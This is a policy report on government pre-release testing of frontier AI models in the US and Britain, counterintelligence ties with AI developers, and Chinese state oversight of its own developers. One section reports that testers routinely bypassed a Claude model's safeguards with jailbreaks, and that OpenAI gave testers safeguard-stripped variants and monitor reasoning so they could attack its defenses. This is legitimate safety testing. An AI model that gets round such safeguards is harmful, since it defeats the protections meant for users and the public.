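At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a group of governments and developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before release. The agreement was not binding. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) anything close to early access.

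In August 2024, the United States signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for publishing test results, and some frontier developers had not signed one.

CAISI made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government soon deleted the web page that described them. ARY News could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

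### A test of Claude

In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October. They compared it with the previous Sonnet and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards.

The British testers used hacking challenges from public competitions and others they had kept private, and sorted them by the skill a person would need. At the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the new model solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best older model. On software engineering tasks, it scored 66%, compared with 64% for the best older model. The testers could also routinely get past its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.

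The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them about four weeks after it. Officials therefore learned a little before the public did that the new model was slightly better at hacking than its predecessors. The tests of AI development were the most relevant to automated research, but they measured what the model could do for a tester and could not show how much of Anthropic's own research it was doing.

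### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration set up a more formal system after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it held back from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had been arguing over who should test such models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The June 2 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), largely settled the argument in the NSA's favor by putting the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and requiring them only to consult Commerce. It gave the three agencies until August 1 to do two things.

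The order's first task was to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets this threshold after consulting other officials. Most commentators think the director also decides which models pass it, though the order's wording, read strictly, covers only the threshold. The order concerns only hacking, so a model that could design a pathogen or run a research program but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered.

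The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help the government choose those partners.

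The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. But a developer may already have been using the model for months. Suppose the developer finishes a model on March 1 and plans to give it to partners on June 1 and put it on sale on July 1. Under the framework, the government would get access on May 2 at the earliest, two months after the developer's own staff. If the developer never plans to release the model, the 30 days never begin. It could still ask the government to assess the model, but it would have little reason to.

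An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

That part of the order may not be read as authorizing a mandatory license or permit for new models. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, objected that the scheme was still partly compulsory: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." But the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so a developer that refused to take part could probably delay the label until release.

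### The framework and the companies

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it went through the document with more than ten companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. Officials told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models for now. The White House has shown the framework only to companies in the process and had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

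Late in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers, or test one for security. Much of the talk was about adopting AI for the agency's own work. Kosiba did not name any company or say whether any had shown the NSA an unreleased model.

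There is no official list of participants. The table combines companies reported to have testing agreements, companies that the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names as participants in the framework process, and signers of an accord that Trump announced on September 29.

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI or its predecessor | Named in the framework process | Signed the September accord |
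|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 2026 | Yes | No |
| xAI | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Meta | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | None known | Yes | Yes |

A company taking part in the process may not have handed over a model. As of late August, it was unclear whether the testing program was fully operating.

### The September order and accord

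Trump also signed an executive order on September 29, but it has little to do with testing. It directs federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gives the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order is presumably why CAISI has a new name.

The accord, which matters more, is a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company promises strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord says Congress might later make these steps law.

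None of these promises gives the government new access to a model. The auditors report to the company's board, and officials would still have to ask to read their findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

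Trump later announced a task force to coordinate AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Its leader is Jay Clayton, who coordinates the spy agencies as Director of National Intelligence, so he now has a large part in deciding how the government treats the companies that show those agencies their models.

### What testers get, and what they do not

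At a minimum, testers get a finished or nearly finished model, and they usually send it questions and tasks through the company's servers. In one respect, CAISI has more access to Chinese models whose weights it can download. The developer may also keep training the model after the test, so the released version can differ from the one officials saw.

Developers sometimes give testers a version of a model without safeguards, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still be able to answer them, and a tester who saw only refusals would underestimate it. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving the British institute variants of its ChatGPT Agent with some safeguards removed. It also supplied internal policy guidance, early versions of its safety systems, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. This material helped the testers attack the safeguards, but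 it contained little about how OpenAI had trained the underlying model.

The executive order does not require developers to describe their training methods, their failed training runs or how much of their research AI does. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. A company could answer all of those questions without disclosing a better model that it was using only internally.

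Companies sometimes tell officials about research that no release would have revealed. The best example comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report of December 6 that relies mostly on unnamed sources. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

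Part of this account became public the day before the report, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had chosen to tell the government about the progress months earlier. Outsiders don't know what else the companies may have kept to themselves.

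### The criticisms

Members of both parties have complained about the secrecy. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to judge models. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. His letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because other researchers and companies rely on its findings. According to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, gave the order, citing national security. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the order either did not cover them or did not last.

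CAISI has good reason to keep PortBench's test questions secret, but that does not explain why the White House also hides the program's rules. The White House could publish how long a review lasts, who sees the results and how a company can appeal, without revealing any of the questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on the developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and the agencies would keep the final decision. The checks would take some extra time,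 and even a week would be a substantial delay in a review limited to 30 days.

The focus on hacking suits the NSA, which knows a great deal about it, and hacking was the danger that most worried officials in the spring. CAISI's own agreements are broader and also cover biological risks. But there is still a large gap, because neither program is known to measure how far a company has automated its research.

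Critics disagree about how voluntary the system is. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that the executive order left companies free to release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, thinks companies can't realistically refuse once the White House decides a model threatens national security.

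Events since June mostly support Ji. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials approved one by one. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

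A threat to block sales works only on companies that want to release something. It gives a developer a strong reason to show officials the model it hopes to sell, and may give it a reason not to mention a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the reviews are inconsistent, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous models, while OpenAI wants Congress to set a single national standard. Either proposal would make the rules clearer, but a law that applied only at release would still not cover models kept inside the company.

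### A tester that also spies

The NSA has its own uses for the models it tests. When a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, whoever learns of the flaw first has an advantage. The agency could tell the software's maker, or keep the flaw secret and use it to enter a foreign network. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the NSA already uses versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

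A company might reasonably worry that the government's hackers would use a model it had submitted for safety review. The executive order makes early access subject to "use" and nondisclosure requirements, which could forbid this, but the details are presumably in the unpublished framework. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, so defenders should learn about some of the flaws found using the models.

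Kosiba answered that people at the NSA will always check that its use of AI complies with the law. That addresses a different worry, because spying on foreign networks is lawful and is the NSA's job. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, gave a better defense in May, saying it would be "insane" for the spy agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyberdefense (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). Himes also wanted the Commerce Department involved. That would be a partial safeguard, since Commerce's CAISI does no spying and has less reason to keep a flaw secret.

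### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, demanded that Anthropic relax its limits on military uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and believed that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was still going on in late August.

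The NSA kept working with Anthropic even though it belongs to the same department. In April, the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). By August, the NSA had exemptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models.

Parts of the NSA later lost access to Mythos 5 because of the separate dispute over export controls, and they could get it back once the administration lifted its restrictions. There is no public evidence that Anthropic ever withheld a model from government testers in retaliation. It had good reasons not to, since it was seeking the government's approval for later releases and has long argued for more testing.

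Access continued largely because the NSA badly wanted Mythos. A developer with a less useful model, or one that had given up on selling to the government, might not get the same exemptions. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic's staff became less forthcoming during the lawsuit. They could have delivered every model on time but stopped mentioning what they were working on next.

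## Counterintelligence partnerships between security services and AI companies

Officials feared that China would steal the encryption research that VandeHei describes. A developer that attracts foreign spies has reason to talk to a security service, even if it does not want the government to test its models. The service also learns about the company from these talks.

### What each side gives

Suppose the NSA learns from an intercept that a Chinese hacking group controls a particular server. The agency gives the server's address to an American developer but withholds anything that would reveal how it knows. The developer searches its logs, finds that two of its machines contacted the server last month, and tells the government. The FBI may then help work out what the intruders took. Any employees with security clearances can get a classified briefing on who the hackers work for.

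Companies also report suspicious activity to security services, such as an engineer copying files before resigning or a cluster of fake accounts being used for distillation. A recruiter who offers an engineer a well-paid consulting job may look harmless to one company, but if four companies report the same recruiter, the FBI has a lead.

The right-hand column of the table is inferred from what each kind of help would require.

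| Help for the company | What the service is likely to learn |
|---|---|
| Threat warnings | Whether the attackers got in, and which machines they reached |
| Vetting of staff | Who has access to the most sensitive projects |
| Help after an intrusion | How the network is laid out, where the weights are and what is missing |
| Data center security | How many chips there are, what kind, and who can enter |
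| Practice attacks | How easily a skilled thief could steal a model |

Most of the information that security services get through these partnerships concerns where a company keeps its secrets and how well it guards them. An FBI agent might know that 60 people can open the files of an internal model without knowing how well the model performs. A change in security can be a clue to the company's progress. If the company moved the project to a separate network and cut the list from 60 people to 12, it probably thought it had something valuable, but the agent still would not know what it was.

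### What NSPM-11 orders

In NSPM-11, his memorandum of June 5, 2026, Trump called for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" to get the best models to military and intelligence staff quickly. Government Executive (2026) reported this as a call for agencies such as the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build relationships with AI companies. The passage in the memorandum covers the whole "national security enterprise" and does not single out either agency.

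A later clause gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI from spies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting, joint practice attacks, better security at data centers, and security research that companies cannot do alone.

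Trump addressed the memorandum to the FBI's director, among others, but no clause gives the bureau a duty by name. This omission is strange because the FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States. The bureau can still help companies under its existing powers.

The partnerships clause gives the Director of National Intelligence a job besides collection on foreign AI, and the two could support each other. For example, if a source in China reported that a laboratory there could not get its chips to work together, American engineers who had solved that problem would be likely targets, and their employers would benefit from a warning.

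The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. An agency that has fallen out with a supplier, as the Defense Department has with Anthropic, could therefore keep exchanging warnings with it.

### The NSA's center and the FBI

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023 and said it would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, according to MeriTalk. The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, according to the NSA. It is part of the agency's cybersecurity mission and sits within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies.

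The center's stated mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industry. NSPM-11 goes beyond this mission by offering willing AI companies technical support like that given to defense contractors. The NSA has offered contractors a free service that blocks connections to known malicious websites. Such a service also records which dangerous sites a company's machines tried to reach. These records help detect intrusions but contain no information about training runs.

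Unlike the NSA, the FBI can interview suspects and search homes with a warrant. Its San Francisco office covers Silicon Valley. When the FBI publicly discusses its work with AI companies, it usually cites the prosecution of Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, a former Google engineer.

### The Leon Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He copied their contents into the notes application on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

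The files described Google's chips, the software that lets them communicate, and the system that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors said there were 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The charges did not concern model weights.

Google had defenses that should have made this difficult. It monitored file transfers, limited network access for employees traveling in China, and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. But Ding spent about five months in China in 2022 and 2023, and security footage later showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge to make it look like he was at the office.

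Google noticed Linwei Ding only in December 2023, after he uploaded more files. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. On about December 29, Google learned that he had pitched his own company, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing the month before. Google then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began. The first FBI action described in the indictment is the execution of a search warrant on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight was due to leave.

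Google's own staff therefore discovered what Ding was doing, but late. By questioning Ding on its own, Google may also have prompted him to leave, when the FBI might have preferred to watch him and find out whom he was working with. Google's staff finally caught him because he had presented himself as a chief executive to a room of investors. This was not secret, and someone who followed Chinese AI startups could have noticed it first.

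Through the investigation, the government also obtained technical information about Google. The files that agents found in January 2024 included specifications for version 6 of Google's AI chip, which the company did not announce until that May. It is not public whether anyone outside the case read the files.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially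 overturned* (2026). The evidence fell short because the thefts charged ended in April 2023, while prosecutors' best evidence of Ding's plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn.

Chhabria upheld the trade secret convictions and sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the startup program that had funded it and three related companies.

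### Two sets of testimony to Congress

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said years of focusing on terrorism had diverted resources from tracking Chinese spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, expected AI itself to help detect human spies.

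Defense One added that recent executive orders on quantum computing directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect that research, but the White House had created no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI. The partnerships under NSPM-11 are the closest equivalent, and companies can decline them.

David Feith, a senior fellow at the conservative think tank Hudson Institute, made a more detailed proposal in separate testimony to the same committee. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* called for a lasting "security compact" between the government and frontier developers. The government would supply classified warnings, investigators and help with vetting. In return, developers would meet serious standards for controlling access, monitoring their networks and checking suppliers.

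Feith also described a "counterintelligence threshold", which a company crosses when its technology becomes important enough for a foreign service to want it. The idea mainly concerned startups in fields such as fusion, quantum computing and space, since OpenAI is already a known target. A startup can cross the threshold within months, when a prototype suddenly works. Feith complained that the US government has no systematic way of noticing this, and often finds out because the company wins a defense contract or discovers a break-in. Once a company crossed the threshold, the government would offer it a named contact, a voluntary security assessment and better warnings. The company could face stricter duties if it received classified information.

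This is a sensible way to ration help, but Feith does not say what measurement would qualify a company for it. An official would need to know that the prototype worked, and a startup may keep that secret until it has raised money. The test for an AI startup might be the size of its training runs, but that would miss a small team that had found a much more efficient method. American agencies would have to watch American startups about as closely as they should have watched DeepSeek, but under tighter legal limits.

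### Why both sides hold back

Many of the people a vetting program would examine most closely are foreign-born. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions came from China than from the United States. Some of these researchers remember the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ended in 2022 after several cases against scientists failed. A company that let the FBI review its staff could lose good researchers who did nothing wrong, perhaps to a competitor that refused such reviews.

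These partnerships could also deter foreign customers. In 2013 the Snowden documents showed that the NSA was collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other American companies, and foreign customers began to ask where their data went. A German manufacturer might likewise hesitate to give its designs to a chatbot whose maker works closely with the NSA, even if the company and the agency discuss only hackers.

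Companies may also fear that help will turn into control. A developer that reports a break-in to the NSA admits a weakness to an agency that can affect whether it may release its next model. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes NSPM-11 as a way for the government to gain leverage over technology it cannot build itself. Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memo combines contracts and shared intelligence with the threat of termination. Horowitz doubts that people will trust the Trump White House to apply it responsibly.

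A company can also decide not to report an incident to the government. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported the following year that OpenAI had not told the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI was better placed to check whether the hacker had such ties.

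Agencies have reason to say little, because a precise warning can expose its source. If the NSA told a developer that a Chinese ministry had a copy of a particular memo, and the ministry learned of the developer's response, it could work out that someone was reading its files. The warning might even reach the ministry's spy, if the spy worked on the developer's security team.

Often there is also nobody at the company who is allowed to hear the details. Security clearances normally go only to American citizens with an official need for them, so the engineer who best understands a vulnerable system may be ineligible. The agency can then pass on a vague unclassified version, such as advice to watch for suspicious logins, but the company is probably already doing that. This is less of a problem at developers that do classified work for the government. Hiring former intelligence officers also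 helps, because they know how to interpret a guarded warning and some can regain their clearances quickly. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been recruiting from US intelligence to counter foreign spies. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

### Are the developers already penetrated?

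Some people think espionage against American AI laboratories has already succeeded. In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that he assumed China was getting nightly downloads of the laboratories' research and code. He was arguing against restrictions on open models, and the claim helped his argument because there is little point in hiding what China already has.

The public evidence is much weaker than that. Ding stole a great deal from a leading developer, but the judge found no adequate proof that he did it for the Chinese state. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 was not a foreign agent, as far as the company knew. In October 2026, *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026), a post on the conservative commentary site Hot Air, reported that OpenAI had uncovered a spy at its office. The post's tags include Saudi Arabia and an FBI investigation. If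 the account is right, this is the most direct evidence of the three, but it involves one spy rather than nightly downloads, and the tags suggest a link to Saudi Arabia rather than China.

The July testimony to Congress adds little. The witnesses had good reasons to think that China wants these companies' secrets, but Defense One's account of the hearing contains no new case in which China obtained them. Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

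Distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts is weak evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because a Chinese developer with a stolen copy of Claude could query it on its own servers. But a Chinese spy agency might keep a stolen model to itself, or might have stolen research notes but no weights.

The shortage of proven cases is not very reassuring, however. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Google took 19 months to find it. A trained officer with help from Beijing could probably go undetected for longer. Feith notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its guards, fences and desert location.

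On quite modest assumptions, at least one leading AI developer is likely to employ an undiscovered foreign spy, but the claim that all of them do would need evidence that nobody has published. Suppose there are five leading developers, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of employing such a spy. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), while the chance that all five do is about 0.03% (0.2⁵). The one-in-five figure is invented, and the risks are not really independent, because a service that succeeds at one company will try the same method at the next.

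The best evidence that a developer's code had been stolen would come from the thief's computers. If an American agency found the developer's unreleased code on a computer in Beijing, it would know that someone had stolen it, though perhaps not how. It might wait months before telling the developer, for fear of losing its access to that computer.

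## How the Chinese state watches its own developers

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to let officials try it first. The state may also own shares in the company, review its foreign deals and decide whether its chief scientist can attend a conference abroad. American companies, by contrast, can decline to work with the FBI or to show the NSA a new model.

No law specifies what a party organization, a state shareholder or a state-funded data center should pass on to Beijing, so the table's entries for those three are partly inferred.

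| Channel | Legal basis | What officials can get | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | Rules of 2022, extended to generative AI in 2023 | Type of algorithm, its uses, a self-assessment | Within 10 working days of starting a service |
| Security assessment and model filing | Interim Measures of 2023, Article 17 | Safety documents and test accounts | Before public launch |
| Party organization | Party constitution and Company Law | Whatever members report | At any time |
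| State shareholding | Company Law and the investment contract | Accounts, and board papers if the state has a director | At meetings or on request |
| State-funded computing | Terms of each local program | Size and cost of the computing contract | On application |
| Duty to assist intelligence work | National Intelligence Law of 2017 | "Support, assistance and cooperation" | On request |
| Travel approval | Border rules of September 2026 and earlier practice | Names and travel plans of key staff | Before each trip |
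| Review of foreign deals | Export control and investment rules | Details of the technology and the buyer | Before the deal or transfer |

### Registration and testing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began registering algorithms in March 2022. It focused at first mainly on recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a user's feed. The Interim Measures of July 2023 applied the same duties to generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a category that covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

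The CAC then quietly added a much harder procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes it based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its data labeling rules, a list of blocked keywords and its own test questions. It also gives provincial officials, or possibly outside testers working for the CAC, accounts to question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they question it again.

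Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's finding. No company formally fails, but one whose model keeps giving the wrong answers can stay offline for a long time.

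The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 439 by June 2025, according to MLex. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up.

Officials mostly test the model's answers. A government standards committee's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) includes guidance on answering questions about China's history and political system. Companies must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or inappropriate, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The requirements also call for an assessment of the model's hardware and software supply chain. This assessment is probably the most useful part of the file for judging a developer's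 progress, since it could show which chips the company depends on.

The Interim Measures do not define high-risk systems, as the law firm Covington (2023) pointed out. A model attracts scrutiny because of its audience, regardless of its abilities. Even a weak chatbot needs a filing if it has a million users. Article 2 exempts organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company's own researchers can use a highly capable model without a filing. The April 2023 draft was broader, according to Tech Jack Solutions, but the CAC narrowed it after companies and government research institutes objected.

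Companies don't have to state in the filing how much of their research AI does. An official with a test account could find out whether the model writes good code, but not whether it launched most of the company's experiments last month.

### One model from training to launch

Lantern is the fictional developer whose research director said its model "does most of the research". Suppose it starts training a successor to that model in January. It rents the chips from a data center owned by a city government and pays partly with computing vouchers, so the city learns how many chips Lantern is using and for how long. If a state fund has a seat on Lantern's board, the fund's director may already have seen the budget.

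Training ends in April, and Lantern's researchers start using the model to write code and run experiments. No registration rule requires Lantern to tell anyone. In June the chief scientist asks permission to speak at a conference in Singapore, and officials learn who is going and why.

In July, Lantern files for a public launch of its new model. The CAC receives the documents and test accounts three months after Lantern's own staff began using the model. By then Lantern has trained it to avoid political trouble, so the CAC's testers see a more cautious version than Lantern's researchers do. The testers ask for changes to some answers about history, and Lantern launches the model in September.

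In October, Lantern wants to run the model in a Malaysian data center. Under rules the Commerce Ministry proposed that month, Lantern might need an export license, and officials would then examine the technology itself. The proposed rules would not apply if Lantern served its Malaysian customers from China over the internet.

Lantern could also have filed a smaller model in July and kept its best one for research. The city would still know about the chips, and the state fund's director would still know about the budget, but the CAC would have tested only the smaller model.

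### Party members, shareholders and state computers

The party's constitution calls for a party organization wherever at least three full members work, and the Company Law requires companies to support the organization's activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee helps decide major questions. In a private one, its formal role is to guide the company and see that it obeys the law. The party secretary is often one of the company's managers, who may put the company's interests ahead of the party's.

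A party member on the research team could report a breakthrough the same day, though no public record shows such a report from a Chinese AI developer, and many party meetings consist of studying speeches.

The state gains firmer rights when it owns shares in a company. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, an official who had spent much of his career in propaganda. That choice suggests the state cared more about ByteDance's news and video apps than about its research. Shareholders may also read a company's accounts, which show how much it spent on research but not what it discovered.

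The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading developers keep operating despite heavy losses. Beijing's city funds, for example, invested in Zhipu's IPO. A fund manager who has put public money into a company has good reason to ask about its next model, but also has a reason to tell superiors that the company is doing well.

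### The duty to help intelligence agencies

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to support intelligence work. The Federalist (2025), a conservative American magazine, describes the law as giving the government access to data held by businesses operating in China. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires organizations to cooperate when police or state security officers need data to protect national security, though officers are supposed to get approval first.

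A Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse such a request. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek could not take the government to court with a fair chance of winning. But the intelligence law does not make companies send regular reports, so an officer has to know enough to ask for something specific, such as the scores of the company's newest internal model. A vague request would probably get only a general presentation.

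### Travel and foreign deals

Controls on leading AI staff have tightened quickly. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top researchers at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies needed approval to go abroad. On September 15 new rules allowed exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for a short holiday abroad, according to the Taiwanese report *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026).

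The main purpose of the restrictions is to keep knowledge in China. But to enforce them, officials need a list of the people who matter, and by keeping it current they would learn who had joined an important project. The restrictions could also backfire. Bloomberg's report, as summarized by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, suggests that ambitious researchers may have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Those who leave would be beyond the reach of most of the restrictions, and some might talk to the CIA.

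In April 2026 the state planning agency also ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders. Early in the summer the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The people who described the meetings did not say whether anyone had shown officials an unreleased model.

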